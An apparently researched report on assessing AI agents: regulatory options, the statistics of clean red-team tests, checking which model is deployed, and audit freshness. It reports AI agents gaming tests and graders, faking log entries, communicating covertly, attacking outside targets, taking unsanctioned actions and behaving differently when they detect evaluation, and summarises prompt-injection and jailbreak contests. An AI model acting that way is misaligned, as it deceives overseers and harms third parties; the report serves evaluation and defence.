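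Voluntary schemes can also become an excuse for never passing a law. The Federation of American Scientists' *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* warns that leaving them in place indefinitely could produce "a decade of voluntary commitments and no enforceable accountability". BGR, a lobbying firm, noted the opposite worry, that the June order's voluntary system would later become compulsory. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), from the law firm Skadden, describes that system as a possible basis for more substantial federal oversight.

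A possible compromise is a regulator run largely by the industry. In July 2026 the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* suggested that companies and the administration might soon agree on one modelled on FINRA, the private body that most American brokerage firms must join. FINRA writes rules for its members and can fine or expel those that break them. An AI version could update its tests faster than Congress could amend a law, which would partly answer the complaint that tests fixed in law become outdated. But if developers had to join and couldn't release a model without the body's approval, it would still be a compulsory check before launch, and the largest developers would be well placed to influence the rules.

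## What a passed automated test proves

All four camps use automated tests somewhere, so a shop owner or a regulator will eventually read a report in which no attack worked. How much this should reassure them depends partly on how many attacks were tried and partly on who carried them out.

### What 5,000 clean tests leave open

Suppose an assessor sends the customer-service agent 5,000 hostile emails and none of them results in an unearned refund. The agent may still have a weakness, because a failure that happens once in 10,000 emails will probably not appear in 5,000.

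If n independent tests all pass, the highest failure rate that reasonably fits the result is about 3/n, a shortcut known as the rule of three. At a failure rate of p, the chance that all n tests pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually solve for the p that makes this chance 5%, because at any higher rate the assessor would have seen at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

For 5,000 clean tests the limit is 3/5,000, or 0.06%, which would mean 600 failures in a million uses. At that rate, an attacker who sends 5,000 emails has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, since 1 − 0.9994⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95. A clean result therefore can't rule out that an attacker who makes as many attempts as the assessor would very probably succeed, and emails cost almost nothing to send.

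The 0.06% is an upper limit on the true rate, which may be zero, for example because the payment code checks every refund against the order. The test results don't show whether the rate is zero or a positive number below 0.06%.

More tests lower the ceiling on the failure rate only slowly. To bring it down to one failure in a million, the assessor would need three million clean tests, which would cost $150,000 at five cents each. Even a perfect score on the 1,000 questions sampled under China's rules leaves a possible failure rate of 0.3%. A single failure in 5,000 tests raises the ceiling only to just under 0.1%, so a perfect score and a nearly perfect one differ less than they seem to.

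Whether 0.06% is good enough depends on how much harm a successful attack does. If the shop gets 50 hostile emails a year and each success costs it $200, the expected loss at that rate is about $6 a year, and more testing isn't worth paying for. If one success exposes the whole customer database, a thief has good reason to send thousands of emails, and 0.06% is much too high.

### When the rule of three fails

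The formula assumes that the tests are independent. An assessor's 5,000 emails might be 50 tricks, each worded 100 ways. If the agent resists a trick in one wording, it will probably resist it in most of the others, so the assessor may have learned little more than 50 independent tests would show. The ceiling for 50 tests would be 3/50, or 6%, a hundred times higher than for 5,000. The right figure is somewhere between the two, and nobody can work it out from a count alone, such as the 2,000 scenarios that UiPath cited for its AIUC-1 certificate.

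Published results show that repeated attack attempts are often not independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Gray Swan's results for an older Anthropic model. A single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time, ten attempts 33.6% and 100 attempts 63%. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the last two figures would be about 38% and 99%. Presumably some of the attackers' goals were nearly impossible and others fairly easy, so extra attempts at the nearly impossible ones added little. An average of 4.7% can include a few goals that an attacker will nearly always reach with enough attempts.

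Sending the same email repeatedly is still worthwhile, because a language model may answer it differently each time. Dullien (2026) points out in *An age of experimentation*, his slides for a security conference, that software engineers are used to testing something once and expecting the same behaviour afterwards. A language model adds randomness, so an attack that fails once may work later even if nobody has changed the agent.

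The ceiling also applies only to emails like the ones in the test. If the assessor sent typed emails in English, the result gives no bound for Polish emails or photographs of receipts. The assessor can't draw a truly random sample because there is no list of every email the agent will get. The inference is even weaker if the model can tell a test from real use. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists this ability among the reasons that testing before release has become harder.

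The most serious problem is that attackers don't choose their emails at random. If 600 of a million possible emails use a trick that always works and the rest fail, the average success rate is 0.06%, and a random sample of 5,000 has about a 5% chance of missing the trick. But once an attacker finds it, every email that uses it succeeds, and the attacker can sell the trick to others.

### How models fare against attackers who adapt

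Attacks can succeed more often when the attacker has a whole conversation in which to respond to what the model writes, rather than a single message. *Proprietary Problems*, by Cisco, which sells AI security products, compared the two approaches on 15 models. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 succeeded 2.74% of the time with one message and 24.68% of the time over several. For Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the rate rose from 18.10% to 73.35%.

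Attackers didn't always do better over several messages than with one. A model's single-message and multi-message scores differed by more than 15 percentage points for eight of the 15 models, but neither score was consistently higher, and Amazon's Nova Lite resisted attacks almost 35 points better over several messages. So a company can't just add a safety margin to a single-message score, and has to test conversations too.

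Public contests go further, because they bring in thousands of people who want prize money and can change their approach as often as they like. Towards AI's *Actual status of AI agents safety* gives the results of a contest that Gray Swan ran with Britain's AI Security Institute in spring 2025, but expresses some doubts about the method. Gray Swan's *Your AI agent can be compromised* describes another of its contests, limited to attacks hidden in material that an agent reads. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that the company relaunched its contests for the age of AI agents in October 2026, with $300,000 in prizes. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public website of test results, gives the figures for a November challenge.

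| Contest | Attackers | Attempts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2025, 22 models | Nearly 2,000 | 1.8 million attacks | Nearly every agent gave way within 10 to 100 attempts |
| Hidden instructions, 13 models | 464 | More than 272,000 | 8,648 successes, about 3% |
| November 2026, 26 models | 4,508 | 5.7 million messages | 157,308 successes, 2.8% |

In the November contest, attackers succeeded in 0.3% of attempts against the hardest model to break and 11.4% against the easiest. At 0.3%, an attacker would need about 1,000 messages for a 95% chance of success, assuming each attempt was independent. Attackers sent about 1,260 messages each on average, but spread them over many models.

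Only 1,179 of the 4,508 attackers broke anything. A company that had hired one of the other 3,329 to test its agent might well have received a report with no successful attacks. A reader of such a report should therefore ask what else the same testers or software have broken.

These contests test models, not finished products with safeguards such as a refund cap, but they show why a fixed list of attacks becomes outdated. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker showed a map of successful contest attacks and said that none of the static benchmarks contained this data. A developer can fix every weakness on last year's list and still be vulnerable to most of the attacks the contestants found.

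FAR.AI has tried measuring an attacker's costs instead of a success rate. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026) tested the safeguards of four leading models under identical conditions to find how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Defeating the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300 each, while those of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks.

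The cost of finding a reliable attack is easier to use than a percentage. If it takes $300 to find a reliable way to extract a $200 refund, the attacker makes a profit on the second refund, and the shop should worry. If it takes $50,000, most thieves will go elsewhere. The cost will fall as attacking software improves, so the figure should be given with the date of the test.

### Why two success rates may not be comparable

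Suppose one vendor reports a 2% attack success rate and another reports 40%. The 2% is measured per email, while the 40% is the share of goals that attackers reached within 100 emails. If attempts are independent, the first vendor's rate rises to 87% over 100 emails. The second vendor's rate is equivalent to about 0.5% per email, so its agent is probably safer.

This mistake occurs in published research. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a well-known study that reported success rates of 89% for its own attack method and 31% for an older one. The study generated one response per harmful request with the older method and 392 with the new one. It counted the new method as successful on a request if the response judged most promising was harmful. Even an attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in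 392 tries.

Chouldechova and colleagues then tested how much repetition alone could achieve. They gave an older open model plain harmful requests, up to 50 times each, and got a harmful answer to 83% of them. The best of 17 specialised methods in an earlier comparison had scored 88% on the same model. The two studies used slightly different judges, but much of the specialised methods' apparent success seems to have come from repeated attempts.

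Poorly chosen questions can also make a comparison misleading. One set of "harmful" requests included a question about how to use adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues found that, in the same set's category for forbidden political activity, answering would clearly break the provider's rules in only one case out of ten. A high score on such a set is therefore weak evidence that a product is dangerous.

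Success rates also depend on the attacker. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) asked 71 people to attack conversational shopping agents with and without help from AI models. Their mean success rate was 4.0% without help and 14.2% with it. An audit report that gave either number as a property of the shopping agent alone would omit the effect of the help the attackers had.

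A model's settings also affect the result. In Cisco's tests, turning on Grok 4.1 Fast's reasoning mode cut the success rate of attacks spread over several messages by almost 45 percentage points. Some differences remain even when everyone follows the same procedure. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies*, warn that a success rate applies only to one session and may not be reproducible, so they suggest running the whole test several times. They also advise against comparing different applications by this number alone, because the questions should suit the application, such as banking questions for a banking chatbot.

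The contests in the table above have the same problem. In the hidden-instructions contest, an attack counted only if the agent also concealed what it had done from the user. In the November contest, an attempt was one message. The rates of 3% and 2.8% therefore don't show that models barely improved between the two.

### How a judge's mistakes shift the score

An AI model that judges the replies can miss real successes and count failed attacks as successes, so the reported rate is a mixture:

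reported rate = (share of real successes the judge recognises × true rate) + (share of failed attacks it wrongly counts × (1 − true rate))

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems that are equally easy to attack and a judge that is 80% accurate on both. The judge's error rates in the table follow from their figures.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 50% | 50% |
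| Real successes that the judge recognises | 76% | 90% |
| Failed attacks that it wrongly counts | 16% | 30% |
| Judge's overall accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Reported success rate | 46% | 60% |

System B looks much worse only because the judge grades its replies more harshly. This can happen in practice. Chouldechova and colleagues cite researchers whose judges often mistook one older Claude model's style of refusal for compliance but rarely made this mistake with other models.

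An assessor can correct for this. People read a sample of each system's conversations, estimate the judge's two error rates for that system, and solve the equation for the true rate. For System B, that means (0.60 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30), which gives 50% again. If real successes are rare, the sample has to be fairly large to include enough of them to estimate how many the judge misses.

Failures that the judge misses also weaken the rule of three. If the judge recognises only 80% of failures, 5,000 tests without an alarm leave a possible failure rate of up to 0.075% rather than 0.06%, which is a modest change. The problem is much worse if the judge never recognises one kind of failure, such as an address spelled out in words, because no number of clean tests would give any information about how often that kind occurs.

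Simple scoring rules can go wrong too. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 leading models 23 hacking exercises. A model passes an exercise by submitting a secret string of text that it should be able to get only by breaking in. Some models searched the internet for published solutions, and others read the string from the testing system's files. An audit of 1,518 runs showed that 37.1% of the passes under ordinary instructions involved cheating. On average, models passed 41.5% of the exercises but solved only 26.1% honestly.

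Earlier audits had found far less cheating, in 0.3% of all logs and in 3.4% of successful runs. When Kouremetis told the models not to cheat, the strictest instructions cut cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. Anyone who uses an AI model as an attacker should therefore check how it succeeded. If the model found the test's answer file, it exposed a flaw in the test, and its success may show nothing about the product.

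### Gray Swan's public comparison

Gray Swan's tracker, launched on 1 December 2026, has 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. It shows what a careful automated comparison can offer and how far a reader can rely on one.

One benchmark measures reward hacking, in which an agent takes a shortcut that satisfies the scoring system without doing the job properly. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each model goes through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent that had to free disk space deleted a large file that another team was using.

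Cheating rates ranged from 0.8% of runs for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1% of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, and Grok 4.7 in 50.9%. Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5. A buyer can be confident that Opus 5.5 cheats less than Grok 4.7 in these scenarios, but should be much less sure about small differences between the agents that cheated least. Each score is an average over 25 scenarios, so always cheating in one scenario would add four percentage points.

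A model that does well on one benchmark can do badly on another. Google's newest models did worse than OpenAI's and Anthropic's on reward hacking but were among the strongest against hidden instructions. On the hidden-instruction benchmark, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded against NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. In the November contest, 11.4% of individual attempts against the same model succeeded. At that rate, 15 independent attempts would succeed at least once about 84% of the time, so the number of attempts could account for most of the difference.

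Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that they stay out of training data. This makes the scores harder to game, but outsiders can't check whether the questions are sensible, the way Chouldechova and colleagues did with the dating apps. The tests also run models in environments that Gray Swan built, so the company that sells the customer-service agent could use them to decide which model to rent, but a shop couldn't use them to decide whether the agent is safe with its refund tool.

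### A flaw, a property and an absence

An automated audit is most convincing when it finds something. If one email makes the agent pay a refund that isn't owed, that single case proves the flaw exists, and anyone who doubts it can resend the email and check the payment records. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt this use of red-teaming from most of their criticism and call it a kind of "existence proof".

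A claim that the agent has a certain property needs stronger evidence than a passed test, because the claim covers cases that nobody has tried. For ordinary code, a mathematical proof can sometimes provide that evidence. An engineer specifies exactly what the code should do and writes a proof that it does this for every possible input. A program called a proof checker then verifies each step.

The security firm Trail of Bits used this method to review Miden, a system that lets people prove they carried out a computation correctly. Miden's core library is written in a new low-level programming language with hardly any tools of its own. According to *Auditing in the age of (good enough) AI* (Dahlgren, 2026), the firm's AI agents spent six months building tools for the review before the code was ready. The agents wrote software that translates the library's code into a more readable form, a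 program that searches it for suspicious patterns, and a model of the Miden machine in the language of the proof checker Lean.

The work with Lean produced 95 machine-checked proofs of correctness, which cover a large part of the library. For example, a proof about a short routine in Miden's language that checks whether a 256-bit number is zero covers all of the roughly 10⁷⁷ possible values. Testing a billion values a second for the age of the universe would cover a negligible fraction of them.

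The proofs assume that a Lean model of the machine is accurate, so a mistake in the model could leave a flaw in the real machine undetected. They also don't cover every part of the system. The same review found that Miden's code failed to check a value supplied from outside, which would have let an attacker forge signatures and steal money from account holders.

A few parts of the customer-service agent suit this treatment. An engineer could probably prove that the payment code never issues a single refund above $200, whatever the language model outputs. That would be a better guarantee than testing with any number of hostile emails. But it wouldn't rule out fifty refunds of $200 to the same customer unless the engineer had also written a limit on the total.

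"The agent never pays an undeserved refund" is hard to state precisely, because whether a refund is deserved may depend on whether a kettle was really broken, which no program can tell from an email. "The agent never does anything harmful" is even vaguer. Proofs take much less work to write with AI, but they still require a precisely stated property. Testing a sample of emails can't establish either claim, because the next email may be one that tricks the agent.

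A September revision to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) added a caveat about the company's own tests: "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". A certificate that reports no successful attacks should include a similar caveat, the number of attempts and a description of the attackers.

### AI systems as auditors

Supporters of automated audits can reply that these calculations describe a tester who picks emails at random, whereas today's testing software reads the code and uses attempts that nearly worked to devise better ones. If a highly skilled attacker searches hard for a way in and finds none, that is much stronger evidence than 5,000 failed random attempts, although no simple formula measures its strength.

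Recent results support this. Tools built by AI agents exposed the signature flaw in Miden, and Dahlgren credits them with making the review deeper. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of skill at exploiting software flaws. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reported in December 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra models had beaten the hardest cyber range (a simulated computer network for practising attacks) yet built by Britain's AI Security Institute. A twelve-person company can now rent an AI attacker that it could not have afforded two years ago.

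This is a good argument for requiring automated attacks, and it makes a human-only security review hard to defend. It is a weaker argument for relying on a pass, because criminals can rent capable models too, and in six months they can attack with a better one than the auditor had. The auditor has some advantages, such as access to the source code and the chance to go first, but loses them if the audit gives the attacking model neither the code nor enough time.

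Finding flaws is also the part of an audit where success is easiest to recognise, because it is clear whether a break-in worked. There is less reason to trust AI models with the judgements an assessor has to make that can't be checked this way, such as which harms to test for and whether the evidence is good enough to put the product on sale.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) provides some indirect evidence. It tests whether models can judge proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals, selected because the researchers were confident in their scores and the two proposals' scores were at least two points apart on a five-point scale. For each pair, a model has to pick the proposal the researchers preferred, so guessing would score about 50%.

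The best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60%, while human researchers scored an estimated 77%. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored close to chance, although both did very well on general tests of AI agents. The margin of error for each model was about ten percentage points, so Fable 5's lead over chance is uncertain.

The human figure also needs to be read with care. Baig and colleagues estimated it from the scores of researchers in the opposing discussion pair, and often a different person scored each proposal. Agreement was 83% on the 50 pairs of proposals for which another researcher had scored both. Before any discussion or selection, it was 53%. People also find research hard to judge, and the test leaves out the cases on which they disagreed most.

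The results suggest that skill at breaking into computers can grow without a matching improvement in judgement. However, the judgement tested was choosing between research proposals, and deciding whether a customer-service agent is ready for sale may well be easier. Software can do most of the attacking while people decide what counts as enough.

That division works only if the people make the decisions themselves. In Park and colleagues' experiment, AI models also flagged possible failures and drafted the audit reports, and the human auditors often accepted both with little change. Four practitioners who reviewed the results wanted to know what the audit had covered, how to repeat each successful attack, and how well the auditing models had performed. As a simple safeguard, an assessor could have people score a sample of conversations before they see the model's verdict.

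## Whether the tested system is the one people use

A test result describes the system that the assessor attacked. The shop may be running a different version, or the agent may behave differently when nobody is testing it. Even a result that was accurate on the day of the test becomes less reliable as the product and its attackers change.

### When the version differs

Configuration drift, such as a loosened filter or a switch to a cheaper model, can invalidate a clean test result. So can changes meant as improvements. An engineer might reword the customer-service agent's instructions to make it more generous to unhappy customers, which could also make it more likely to pay refunds that aren't owed. Another might add a tool for changing delivery addresses after the test, so none of the test's attacks could have targeted it.

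A model's behavior depends on its setup as well as its weights. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two products with identical weights. Fable has extra safeguards that block risky work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, and Mythos relaxes some of them for vetted customers. Anthropic also found that the safety instructions in its claude.ai app improved the model's handling of harmful requests. A company that rents the model and writes its own instructions can't assume the same results.

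Routing between models causes a similar problem. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a deeplearning.ai article, describes how outsiders tested the earlier Claude Fable 5. When its safeguards flagged a request, an older model could answer instead. The testing company Artificial Analysis recorded this on roughly 8% of its tasks. Some evaluators tried to measure Fable 5 alone, while others included the refusals and the substitute's answers. A shop should want results that include both, because its customers would encounter them too.

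Outside evaluators also tend to see a model before it is finished. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, METR (2026) published a summary of its tests, but its observations dated from 23 September and concerned an early snapshot. Sometimes the test has the wrong settings. OpenAI misconfigured its test of GPT-6 Astra on a set of health questions and corrected the scores 19 days after publishing them.

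### Comparing files with cryptographic hashes

A cryptographic hash is a short code that software computes from a file. Changing one character of the file produces a completely different code, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same one. An assessor could use hashes in three steps:

1. On the day of the test, collect everything at the software company that shapes the agent's behaviour: its instructions, filters, list of tools and permissions, refund code, and the name and settings of the rented model.
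2. Compute a hash of each item and print the hashes in the signed report.
3. Later, compute the hashes again from the live system. If one differs, the assessor knows which part has changed.

Matching hashes prove that the files are identical, but not that the live agent is using them, so the assessor should collect the hashes directly from the live system rather than accept a list from the company. A changed hash also doesn't show whether someone corrected a typo or deleted a safeguard.

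The rented model is a bigger problem because the software company has only the model's name, not its weights. If the developer changes the model but keeps the name, all the company's hashes will still match.

### Recognising a model by its answers

An outsider can instead look for a statistical signature, which is a pattern in a model's answers that distinguishes it from other models. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) sets out a method that needs only very short answers. The assessor first puts a set of questions to a trusted copy of the model, many times each, and records how often each answer comes up. The assessor then asks the live service the same questions, or paraphrases of them, and computes a score:

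s = (1/L) × the sum, over L questions, of JSD(trusted answers, live answers)

Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how far apart two sets of frequencies are. In bits, it is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no answers in common. If the trusted copy picks "heads" 80 times in 100 and the live service picks it 50 times, the JSD for that question is about 0.07. The assessor accepts the service as the claimed model if the score s is no higher than a threshold. To choose the threshold, researchers compare samples from the same model with each other, then with samples from different models.

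A related method, model equality testing, checks whether two sets of answers could plausibly come from the same source. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied it to three "shadow" services, which resell access to well-known models. One service sold a model as GPT-5 whose answers were statistically distinguishable from the official GPT-5's. A service that passes may still differ from the official model, since the test covers only the sampled questions.

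These methods can also raise false alarms. *CertClaim* (2026) notes that most of them compare a service with one reference setup, so an honest company that rewrites its instructions may appear to have swapped the model. Some signatures are also unreliable. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026) tested a way to identify related models from the amount of text a service reports processing. The method made no errors on the examples used to develop it. On new pairs of services, only half yielded enough data to judge, and among those the method missed half the cases it should have detected.

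A dishonest seller could also recognise the assessor's questions and send only those to the genuine model. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) concludes that signatures can detect unintended changes, but that proving a model's identity against a motivated adversary is much harder. The developer could make identification easier by training the model to give a secret reply to a secret phrase. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) explains that an outside auditor can't add such a reply afterwards without the model owner's help.

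### Hardware attestation

Hardware attestation gives stronger evidence, but the developer has to take part. A protected processor computes a hash of the software as it loads and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip. The assessor checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the approved version. If the hash covers the model's weights, the developer can prove which model is running without revealing the weights.

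The proof depends on the chip being secure, and it applies only to what the chip measured. It doesn't show that the software company still had its filter on, unless the filter ran on protected hardware too. It also doesn't show that the approved model is any good.

*AEX* (2026) proposes a less demanding measure, in which the provider signs a record linking each request to its reply. The shop could then prove what the provider sent, but it would still have to trust the provider about which model produced the reply.

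| Method | What it proves | Use in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes of files | The files match the approved ones exactly | Routine for ordinary software |
| Statistical signature | The answers resemble the approved model's | Researchers use it to check public services |
| Signed replies | The provider sent this reply to this request | Proposed in *AEX* |
| Hardware attestation | A genuine chip loaded the approved software | Available on server chips, but apparently uncommon for rented AI models |

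For the customer-service agent, the practical choice is probably to hash everything the software company controls and check the rented model's signature every night. This would catch most honest mistakes. A buyer who suspects fraud needs attestation, or an assessor with access to the developer's servers.

### When a system behaves differently under test

Even if the tested system is the same one people use, the result can be misleading if the system can detect a test, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of installing software that detected official emissions tests from signs such as the steering wheel's position. The software ran the pollution controls fully during a test but cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers had uncovered the discrepancy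 by driving the cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment.

People at Volkswagen designed that deception, but language models seem to learn to recognise tests during training without anyone programming them to. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness, and it doesn't by itself imply any intention to deceive.

Several measurements of test awareness were published in 2026. OpenAI replayed past coding tasks with new models and searched the models' written reasoning for signs that they suspected a test. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, did a similar search in its own test environments. Anthropic looks inside the model for signs that awareness of a test affected its choices. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports Anthropic's figures.

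| Model | Test | Share of runs with signs of awareness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's replayed coding tasks | 2.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's replayed coding tasks | 9.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo's environments, at two levels of reasoning effort | 41.1% and 50.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic's behavioural audit | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic's behavioural audit | 43% |

The OpenAI and Anthropic figures aren't comparable because they count different things, but the gap between GPT-6 Astra's scores suggests that the rate depends heavily on how realistic the test is. Tasks taken from real work arouse less suspicion than invented scenarios.

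Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 models 746 transcripts and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. For a random pair of one test transcript and one real one, the weakest models rated the test as more test-like about 76% of the time and the best, Claude Opus 4.6, about 89%, compared with 50% for guessing. Within each closed-source family, the newest model did best. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the American level in a few months.

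### How much awareness changes behaviour

An agent's awareness that it is being tested matters to a shop only if it changes what the agent does, and the evidence on that is mixed. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs on a task with a tempting way to cheat. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt began by stating that the task belonged to a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same statement barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work, done in a couple of days, very tentative.

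Tests can also make models look worse than they are. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in safety tests and in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose did. Correct and incorrect descriptions of the purpose shifted performance substantially in opposite directions. This may help explain the drop in Fable 5.2's cheating, since the added line both mentioned a test and hinted at its purpose.

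OpenAI checked whether GPT-6 Astra behaved better than GPT-5.6 Sol in the replayed tasks because it recognised that it was being tested. Astra had 53% fewer serious misbehaviour flags overall, and about 57% fewer when OpenAI excluded cases where either model's reasoning mentioned a test. This makes test awareness a less likely explanation, though a model may recognise a test without writing about it.

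Apollo was more cautious about its own results. Because awareness was so common and Apollo had only three days, it concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about whether the model pursues the goals its developers intend (its alignment). cheema makes a similar complaint about Anthropic, which measured awareness in Mythos 5.2 but gave little or no estimate of its effect on behaviour.

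A failure may also be misleading if the model misbehaved only because it thought the situation was simulated. Britain's AI Security Institute raised this possibility after GPT-6 Astra attacked outside targets in simulated hacking exercises. But it noted that in earlier incidents, other models had wrongly described real surroundings as simulated before exceeding their permitted limits. An assessor who sees the customer-service agent pay a refund that isn't owed should therefore still report it, even if the agent's reasoning describes the money as fake.

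The assessor can make the test harder to recognise. Unusual customer names help software spot leaks but may also reveal the test, so ordinary-looking names that appear nowhere else would be better. Real emails with the personal details changed are more convincing than invented ones. The assessor could also send a few attacks to the live inbox, the equivalent of Volkswagen's road test, with the shop's permission and a refund cap of $20. A cap in ordinary payment code also works the same way whether or not the model identifies an email as a test.

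### When the test does the damage

In July 2026 OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents through ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. In each one, an agent must break into a target program through a specified flaw and retrieve a secret string. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they shared an internal store of software packages. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how one agent began leaving messages by creating folders in the store's cache. About 1,200 agents joined this message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 of those agents went on to attack Hugging Face.

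The agents' main target was the test's scoring system. Many of the agents that started looking for ways to cheat had tasks that were accidentally impossible. Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to calculate the secret strings without breaking into anything. They didn't submit the strings, because they believed the scorer would check their records and reject any string obtained the wrong way. According to METR, OpenAI had not built that check. The agents spent the next few days trying to swap the target programs, alter their records and tamper with the grading. METR concluded that they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers.

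About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained faked entries, all on a small scale. In some, an agent appeared to run one command while running another. Records of tool calls are usually better evidence than an agent's own explanation, but only if the agent can't edit them. METR's figures are approximate because its data missed a small part of the activity and it relied heavily on AI agents, which it calls "often-unreliable", to read the transcripts.

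Government testers have had a similar failure. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which Britain's AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access and a simulated network to break into. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. The institute no longer turns on internet access by default in such tests. In a milder case, Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that the model recognised a web research test and decrypted the answers.

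An agent that answers customers' emails is unlikely to do anything like this, but the AI model that an assessor uses to attack it might. The assessor should cut the test off from the internet, check beforehand that each task is possible, and keep the scorer and the records on machines that neither the agent nor the attacking model can reach.

### How long a result lasts

Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks. There are four main ways to deal with this, and most schemes combine several.

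| Rule | What it handles well | What it can miss | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | Gradual change, including better attackers | Anything that happens before the date | AI Act certificates, four or five years |
| Retesting on a schedule | Changes that nobody reported | Problems that arise between tests | AIUC-1's quarterly tests |
| Retesting after defined changes | Known changes, ideally before release | Unnoticed changes and new attacks | The AI Act's rule on substantial modifications |
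| Continuous monitoring | Sudden changes in settings or measured behaviour | Harms that nobody chose to measure | The automated part of Brundage and colleagues' proposal |

Suppose each update to the customer-service agent has a 2% chance of opening a serious security hole. If the company updates it every three weeks, or about 17 times a year, the chance of at least one hole in a year would be 1 − 0.98¹⁷, or about 29%. Over the four updates between quarterly tests, the chance would be about 8%. If the company tested every update before release, a hole would reach customers only when the test missed it.

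A test result can become outdated even when the product doesn't change. If someone publishes a new way to hide instructions in a photograph of a receipt, an agent that passed in March may fail in April even if every hash is unchanged. The company therefore needs to test with new attacks on a regular schedule, as well as after every update.

Software can detect many changes automatically. It can compare hashes every few minutes and run a signature check on the rented model overnight. It can also raise an alarm if refunds jump from three to nine per 1,000 emails, though a person may have to find out whether the cause is an attack or a bad batch of kettles.

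The company and the assessor could agree in advance which changes, such as a corrected typo or a reworded greeting, need only an automated retest, much as the US device regulator does with its change plans. A new tool, a new source of customer data or a new model would need a human assessor as well as the retest. Software will detect the tool for changing delivery addresses as soon as an engineer adds it, but a person has to recognise that a thief could use it to redirect parcels.

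Automated checks can miss important changes in how a system is used. If the shop starts selling medicines, the agent, its tools and its instructions may stay the same, and every automated check will pass. But the order records will now reveal customers' illnesses, so a leak would do far more harm. A person has to decide whether the old pass mark is still strict enough.

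## How much delay a thorough assessment costs

Waiting for an assessor costs money whether or not the product has a flaw. If the customer-service agent is sound, the company loses sales and the shops go without a useful tool during the check, but if the agent leaks customers' addresses, the wait may prevent serious harm. How long the company should wait depends largely on how quickly the assessor is likely to find a serious flaw.

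### A simple model of when to stop

All the numbers in this model are invented. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a product has one serious flaw, which would do $50 million of harm after launch, and that each day of delay costs $50,000 in lost benefits. If the flaw exists, the chance that the assessor has found it after t days is

1 − e^(−t/τ)

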